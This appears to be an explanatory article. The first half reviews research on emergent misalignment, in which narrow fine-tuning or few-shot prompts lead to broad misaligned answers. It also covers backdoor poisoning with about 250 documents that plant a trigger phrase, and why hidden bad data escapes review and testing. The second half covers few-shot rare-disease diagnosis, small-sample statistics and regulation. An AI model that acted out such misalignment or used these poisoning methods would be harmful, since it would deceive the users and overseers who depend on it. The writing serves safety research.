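Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts they surveyed failed to predict emergent misalignment. The training examples fit at least two rules. One is to give harmful answers in general, and the other is to give them only on the training topic and behave normally elsewhere. In learning theory terms, the second rule takes more bits to write down because it needs an extra condition. The examples contain no questions on other topics, so they give no reason to prefer the second rule.

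The post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* tests this idea. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To teach a model to give bad advice only on medical questions, the researchers added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

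So a model can learn the narrow habit. But the general version fit the training examples better with a smaller change to the weights, and random noise in the weights worsened its fit less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned.

Surprisingly, the general version fits better, even though both rules call for the same medical answers. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question, and that training penalizes this heavily. Suppose the general model gives each bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11. The narrow model gives it 0.95, except for one question in 50 that it doesn't recognize as medical, where it gives 0.001. Its average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its average loss is also higher,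 at 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 6.9 = 0.19. A commenter objected that models can easily tell when a question is medical, and the researchers had not yet tested the explanation.

When the researchers trained only a very small set of added weights, repeated passes over five examples, rather than thousands, were sometimes enough to cause broad misalignment.

### Villains in the pre-training text

Five examples can't teach a model how a villain talks, so it must have learned that in pre-training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this knowledge inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other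 subjects, and recorded which of 2.1 million features became more active. Then they strengthened or weakened the features whose activity had increased most, one at a time.

The feature with the strongest effect responds mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature directly. On their account, the model learns many characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones that would give such answers, so the model also takes on the rest of those characters' behaviour.

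Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward contains much less information than a written answer, this result also suggests that the model already had the character.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. But changing the pre-training text may not prevent the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment with all four versions of the pre-training data.

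### Closeness to the training examples

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that an evil persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of models and training sets, answers were less harmful the further the question was from the training examples, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Distance had no consistent effect when the researchers told models to act evil, so fine-tuning does something different from making the whole model act evil.

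The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, measured at the layer of the network that gave the best result.

Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also tried removing the pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own pattern lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the pattern found in a version of the model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. A repair based on one training set can therefore worsen a model trained on another.

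The two accounts are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a character that appears more readily when a question resembles the training data.

### Repair with a few good examples

Good examples can change a model as quickly as bad ones. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, its misaligned answers almost disappeared after about 120 examples, although their paper also gives the number as 200. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above normal levels when the retraining ended.

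Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that an apparent, even faster repair depended largely on answer length. About 40 examples of sound financial advice realigned a Qwen model, and a second round of bad advice no longer misaligned it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

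A model can also pass the usual tests but misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. The table shows the rate of misaligned answers in several experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
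| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question |

Instructions to answer in a programming format created the resemblance for the models trained on code. Asking about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip was enough for the model trained on recipes. Retraining on 10,000 good conversations worked much better than mixing them with the bad code, but about one answer in 240 was still misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

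### Eight examples in a prompt

Examples in a prompt can cause the same problem. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments from 2025 in which prompts with bad medical or security examples produced misaligned answers 2–17% of the time, while prompts with insecure code produced none.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with prompts containing eight examples of reckless advice about money or sports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to other questions less than 1% of the time when the examples were presented as documents to consult. The rate was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when they were presented as earlier answers for the model to continue. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller increase, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none.

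In a further experiment with Gemini, an instruction to treat the examples as untrusted evidence reduced the rate to zero.

### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Three others did in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the newer Qwen3.5-397B.

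Li and colleagues, however, found that much smaller models, including Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.1, gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. The findings may differ partly because Li and colleagues scored how harmful the answers were, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if it was significantly worse than the version trained on secure code.

The subject of the examples also matters. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, perhaps because the test included questions about safety and harm.

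Some researchers recommend stopping training early, since models often learn the task before they become misaligned. In models trained on insecure code, this prevented misalignment in five of seven affected runs while preserving at least 90% of the new skill, but it never did so in models trained on medical advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes tests of 29 learning schedules on one model, none of which improved general behaviour without making the model fit the training data less well. Early stopping is worth trying, but developers can't assume it will work.

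### About 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can also plant bad examples in training data, which researchers call data poisoning. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment of this kind on pre-training data, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Including 250 poisoned documents in the training data taught models of every size to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input, but including 100 did not.

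The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's, but worked about equally well on both. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be much harder for large models.

The planted behaviour was narrow, unlike emergent misalignment, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Producing gibberish is also far less dangerous than sabotage by an AI agent. The study didn't show that 250 documents could teach behaviour as complex as sabotage, or that any planted behaviour would survive the safety training that follows pre-training. In one test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

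Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In that experiment, the planted phrase made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. But the team did not demonstrate a complete attack on a system that people use, or pre-train any models as large as today's leading ones.

### What a person reading the data would miss

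A person can read a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but that helps only if they recognize the bad ones. Someone who knows little about security will miss most vulnerabilities in code. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so bad examples that are hard to spot can do at least as much damage as obvious ones.

Suppose 5% of a training set is bad and a reviewer reads 100 examples at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one bad example is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the reviewer recognizes only one bad example in ten, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 39%.

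Testing the model afterwards might not reveal the problem either. With 5% bad data, Wang and colleagues' models still scored 0% on tests of misalignment, although the toxic persona feature had become more active. Visible misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Dubiński and colleagues found that 5% insecure code was enough to cause misaligned answers when the questions resembled the training data.

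A reviewer who read only the answers, without the requests, would miss even more, because the same code can be appropriate for a teacher and harmful to a customer. Some training sets contain nothing a reviewer would call an error. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, led to misalignment.

Pre-training data is far too large to check by hand. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model in the poisoning study would have trained on about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of these at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one.

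Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well, both on unrelated questions and on questions that resemble the training examples. Such tests are unlikely to include an attacker's secret phrase. Monitoring internal features could give an earlier warning, but Wang and colleagues already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for when they found the features they identified.

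## Diagnosing rare genetic diseases from a few known patients

Doctors may know of only a few people with a particular genetic disease. There are more than 7,000 rare diseases, and no public dataset covers them all. According to *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, developers typically have one to five cases per disease to train a model on, and sometimes begin with a single "case" made from the list of symptoms in a reference database. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, and a missed one can leave a family searching for years.

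In June 2025, Emily Alsentzer, Michelle Li and colleagues at Harvard published SHEPHERD, a system that ranks the genes most likely to have caused a patient's disease. They trained it only on simulated patients, according to Zitnik Lab's *Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases*.

### One embedding for patients, symptoms and genes

SHEPHERD starts from a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts in which each link records a known relationship, such as a gene causing a disease or a disease causing seizures. *Knowledge Graph Sparsification for GNN-based Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Cara, Zaripova and colleagues, 2025) uses the same graph, which has about 105,000 nodes and 1.1 million links. A graph neural network gives each node an embedding and repeatedly updates it using the embeddings of linked nodes. In pre-training, the network learns to predict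 which nodes are linked. Genes with similar connections therefore end up with similar embeddings, even if nobody has compared them directly.

A patient enters the system as a list of symptoms in standard terms. The network combines the symptoms' embeddings into one:

p = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the embedding of symptom i, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The network learns to give more weight to more informative symptoms. Suppose a common symptom lies at (1, 0), a distinctive one at (0, 1), gene A at (1, 2) and gene B at (2, 1). With equal weights, the patient lies at (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine similarity to both genes is 0.95. With weights of 0.2 for the common symptom and 0.8 for the distinctive one, the cosine similarity is 0.98 to gene A and 0.65 to gene B.

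The network learns from about 42,000 simulated patients, except for some set aside for testing. To create each one, a program takes the known symptoms of a disease, removes some, replaces others with vaguer terms and adds unrelated ones. It also adds wrong genes that look plausible. Training moves each simulated patient closer to the right gene and further from the wrong ones.

A Prototypical Network needs at least one example to place a new class, but SHEPHERD can place a gene using its links in the knowledge graph. It can therefore suggest a gene even if no other patient has been diagnosed with the same disease. It can also search for similar patients, or describe an unknown disease by the known diseases nearest to it. In place of patient examples, SHEPHERD relies on published medical research and on the simulator's assumptions about how real patients differ from textbook descriptions.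 A gene's position is less reliable if researchers know little about that gene.

### Results on real patients

Alsentzer and colleagues tested SHEPHERD on 465 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose disease other doctors couldn't identify. The network's experts had already found the cause of each patient's disease. The patients had 299 different diseases, 83% of which occurred in only one of them. SHEPHERD ranked the right gene first for 40% of patients, and the gene's average rank was 3.52. With this many patients, chance could shift the 40% by four or five percentage points in either direction.

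Zitnik Lab describes SHEPHERD's performance as strong across disease areas, clinical sites and years of diagnosis. The patients covered 16 disease areas, with an average of about 29 patients per area. If SHEPHERD got 12 of 29 right, its true success rate in that area could range from about 25% to 60%, so the cohort is too small to compare disease areas precisely.

SHEPHERD normally chooses from a shortlist of genes that experts drew up from the patient's DNA. Cara and colleagues tested it without a shortlist on 146 patients from MyGene2, a public collection of cases. It ranked all the genes within two links of the patient's symptoms, about 6,000 on average, and put the right one first in only 10.3% of cases. The patients were different, so the lack of a shortlist may not explain the whole drop from 40%. But a random pick would be right 10% of the time with ten genes and only 0.02% of the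 time with 6,000. Sequencing and expert judgement therefore supply much of the information SHEPHERD needs.

### Newer systems and the first trial with doctors

Two later graph networks improved on SHEPHERD. *PhenoKG* (Zaripova, Özsoy and colleagues, 2025) raised the mean reciprocal rank on MyGene2 from 19.0% to 24.6%. This score averages 1 for a right gene in first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. RareNet, by Cara and colleagues, put the right gene first in 27.2% of simulated patients, compared with SHEPHERD's 13.0%. On the real patients in MyGene2, RareNet scored 13.0% and SHEPHERD 10.3%, but this lead is uncertain because RareNet's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between training runs.

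Much of the recent work uses language models. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared seven of them with Exomiser, an established program that matches symptoms to diseases. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of 5,213 published cases, and the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. But the newest model tested dates from early 2025.

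*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which gives a language model more than 40 tools, including searches of medical literature and earlier cases. DeepRare and five experienced rare-disease doctors received the same lists of symptoms for 163 patients. DeepRare's first answer was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the doctors, who could use search engines but no AI. Doctors usually have more information than this, because they can examine patients and ask questions. Adding genetic data raised DeepRare's accuracy on 168 patients from 39.9% to 69.1%.

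*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, a language model with 32 billion weights that is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The team trained it on about 49,000 published cases and 105,000 synthetic ones, then ran a randomized trial in which 76 doctors completed five cases each. Doctors who could use RaDaR and the internet diagnosed 49.4% of cases correctly, compared with 28.0% for those who had only the internet. Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

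The trial used written cases, so it doesn't show whether patients would receive better care. Chen and colleagues also applied RaDaR to the past records of 113 patients, visit by visit. In 61% of cases, the right disease appeared on RaDaR's list before the doctors first suspected it. However, the list could contain ten diseases at every visit, and following up the wrong ones would have taken time and money.

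Another randomized trial is planned. The trial-tracking website Syfrah lists a study of a rare-disease AI at 13 sites, which is due to start in June 2026 and is not yet recruiting. Veeva's entry for what appears to be the same study describes a crossover design, in which 150 doctors switch from one condition to the other. No prospective trial of SHEPHERD itself appears to have been published.

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Boston Children's Hospital used the company's o3 Deep Research model to re-examine 376 unsolved cases. Its suggestions led to 18 diagnoses (4.8%), although seven of these had already been made elsewhere and were missing from the records the team reviewed. At least two team members checked every suggestion, and a certified laboratory had to confirm the genetic finding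 before it counted as a diagnosis.

### Few training examples, many test patients

Having only one known patient per disease limits what a system can learn about each disease, but patients with different diseases can still be combined into a large test. SHEPHERD had to find the responsible gene in each of 465 patients, who had 299 different diseases that the system had barely or never encountered in a real person. The results give a fairly precise estimate of how often the method works overall, but they don't show how well it works for any one disease.

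How many test patients are enough depends on the claim. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of p and makes no mistakes in n independent tests. The probability of such a perfect record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

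p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n tests without a failure. The 3 comes from the 95% confidence level. The same confidence term appears in the sample-size bound from learning theory, and better prior knowledge doesn't remove it.

| Tests, all successful | 3/n | Exact upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
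| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 465 | 0.65% | 0.64% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Twenty successes in 20 tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,700 if one occurs. Robot researchers can run more trials, but researchers studying a rare disease are limited to the patients who exist. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 70 patients in a country of 70 million, many of them undiagnosed. Even if a system diagnosed all 70 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 4%. For the diseases with a single patient in SHEPHERD's test, one success only shows that the failure rate is below 95%.

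The test cases also have to be independent. Two siblings with the same mutation and similar symptoms provide less evidence than two unrelated patients. Success on 3,000 simulated patients shows only that the system works on the kind of patients the simulator produces.

SHEPHERD fails to rank the right gene first in 60% of patients, so the rule of three matters less for claims about its first answer than for narrower safety claims, such as that the system never gives a high score to a wrong gene when the right one is on the list. Developers can test such a claim on patients with many different diseases, but the result is an average over those diseases.

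### Different hospitals and different records

The rule of three assumes that later patients resemble those in the test. Chen and colleagues found that RaDaR's five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 66.9%, 72.6%, 84.1% and 48.1% of cases at four hospitals. The hospitals treated different diseases, so the rates may have varied partly because some hospitals' patients were harder to diagnose. But a hospital that adopted RaDaR because of the 84.1% result could still get a rate close to 48%.

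Accuracy also depends on how doctors record information. When Chen and colleagues replaced the full notes with lists of standard symptom terms, RaDaR's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 55.6% at the hospital where it had been highest, and from 72.6% to 28.6% at another. A system may therefore work well in one hospital and badly in another that treats similar patients but keeps different records.

Results on public collections of cases can be a poor guide to how well a system will do in a hospital. DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in 74% of MyGene2 cases but 29% of cases from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues think hospital records are harder because their patients are more varied and complex than those in edited case reports. MyGene2 cases are also online, which might help a system that searches the web.

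### Uneven errors

An average can also hide large differences between patients in a test set. One gene, PIEZO2, accounts for 36 of the 146 patients in MyGene2. PhenoApt, an older program that did well on this set, had a mean reciprocal rank of 64.0% for patients with common causal genes and 9.3% for those with rare ones, according to Cara and colleagues. A program can therefore score well by recognizing a few genes that come up often, which is of little use to patients with the rarest diseases. DeepRare's accuracy also varied by type of disease, from 66% for kidney and urinary diseases to 31% for lung diseases.

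Synthetic cases can reduce this unevenness. In RaDaR's training data, real cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding synthetic cases raised this to 32.8%. In a smaller version of the model, the synthetic cases improved accuracy on these diseases by 7.3 points. But nearly 2,000 rare diseases still had no training cases because too little is known about their symptoms to create any.

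Differences between groups of people are harder to measure. ThinkRare, a program at a Canadian children's hospital, searches health records for children who should see a specialist, and has led to 21 diagnoses. Its project manager acknowledges in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) that data may be worse for patients who are not White or who live in rural areas, so a system that relies on detailed records could miss more of these children. If such a group made up 5% of a test with 465 patients, it would have only 23 members, and a measured accuracy of 40% could be off by about 20 points in either direction, which could easily hide a serious disadvantage.

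### Confidence and calibration

A system that is often wrong can still be useful if it indicates when to doubt its answers. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, developers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a system gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The first group's accuracy is 70%, 20 points below its confidence, and the second group's accuracy equals its confidence, so the average calibration error is 10 points.

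In the Boston study, o3 Deep Research gave a confidence score with each answer. On cases with known answers, the score averaged 85.6 for consistently right answers and 42.1 for wrong or unknown ones. The scores helped reviewers decide where to look first, but OpenAI notes that they were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 didn't mean an 85% chance of being right.

Doctors' confidence matters too. In the RaDaR trial, doctors with access to the model were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for doctors without it. The doctors with RaDaR made fewer mistakes overall, but these percentages imply that they made about 33 confident mistakes per 100 cases, compared with 20 for those without it. A doctor who is confidently wrong is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague, so the gain in accuracy may overstate the benefit to patients.

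Spichak describes research by Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country suggesting that doctors may keep trusting an AI's judgement even when new clinical information shows it is wrong. Viñas expects such errors to be especially hard to spot in rare diseases, where doctors have less evidence and experience of their own.

### A list with a known chance of containing the answer

Conformal prediction turns uncalibrated scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs calibration cases, which are patients with known diagnoses whom the system didn't train on. For each one, developers calculate how badly the right gene fits according to the system. The gene's rank can serve as this score, since a higher number means a worse fit. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

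k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the cutoff. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the accepted chance of missing the right gene, say 0.05. For a new patient, the set contains every gene whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

The method works because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the n + 1 scores, provided the patient comes from the same source as the calibration cases. With 19 cases, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the cutoff is the worst of the 19 scores. If the right gene ranked twelfth in the case with the worst score, the system lists 12 genes for each new patient. The new patient's score has a one-in-20 chance of being the worst of the 20, so the list contains the right gene at least 95% of the time.

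With 18 cases, k is 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the system would have to list every gene to guarantee 95% coverage. Avoiding this requires at least 19 cases for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration cases that developers might have collected. A particular set of 19 may happen to contain only easy patients, which makes the cutoff too strict. About one time in 20, coverage is below 85%. This agrees with the rule of three, because all 19 calibration cases fall within the cutoff, and 19 successes with no failures are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%.

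The guarantee is also an average over patients. Coverage of 97% for nine tenths of patients and 77% for the rest averages 95%. Developers can guarantee 95% for a particular group by calibrating on that group alone, but this requires 19 of its members. That is possible for a large hospital or a broad disease area but not for a disease with one known patient. If a new hospital's patients or records differ from those used for calibration, the guarantee may not hold until developers collect new calibration cases there.

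### Handing a case to a clinician

Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee a short list. If a specialist can follow up at most five genes, a hospital might have the system make no suggestion when its list is longer. Suppose a system's first answer is right for 40 of 100 patients. If it answers only for the 30 patients with the highest confidence scores and is right for 27 of them, its error rate falls from 60% to 10%, and doctors examine the other 70 without its help. The hospital would need to check the error rate among those 30 separately, because 95% coverage overall doesn't guarantee 95% coverage among cases with short lists.

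The same kind of ranking can help specialists decide which old cases to reopen. In *aiDIVA*, a program ranked 4,877 unsolved cases, and a clinical expert examined the 500 with the highest scores. This led to 45 new diagnoses, or about one for every 11 cases examined. Nobody examined the remaining cases in the same way, so some of them may also be solvable.

Handing a case to a clinician protects the patient only if the clinician judges it independently. As a precaution, doctors could write down their own diagnosis before they see the system's. A planned trial could then measure how often doctors change a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the system's, and how often they do the reverse.

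### Rules for models that change after approval

Updating a diagnostic model lets it learn from new patients and newly discovered genes. But an update can make it worse at recognizing diseases it learned earlier, and the evidence that led to its approval was about the earlier version. In the United States, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority in 2022 to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

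A plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model each year on data from new hospitals, and to release the new version only if accuracy doesn't fall in any of several patient groups. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as using the model for a different purpose, may need a new review.

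Even with a plan, if an update adds a newly discovered disease, there may be no second patient to test it on. Reusing the same 465 patients for every version also makes the test less reliable, because the manufacturer may gradually select versions that happen to suit those patients.

The European Union's AI Act also allows a system to keep learning after its release without a new assessment, if the manufacturer specified the changes and had them assessed in advance. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess the device, as it does for most diagnostic software. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum percentage. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and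 free of errors. Manufacturers must also limit the risk that a system that keeps learning will train on its own biased outputs.

Under the Act as the EU passed it in 2024, these rules would apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A month later, it also proposed applying the high-risk requirements to medical devices through device law instead of directly. EU device law already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence, regardless of when the AI rules take effect.
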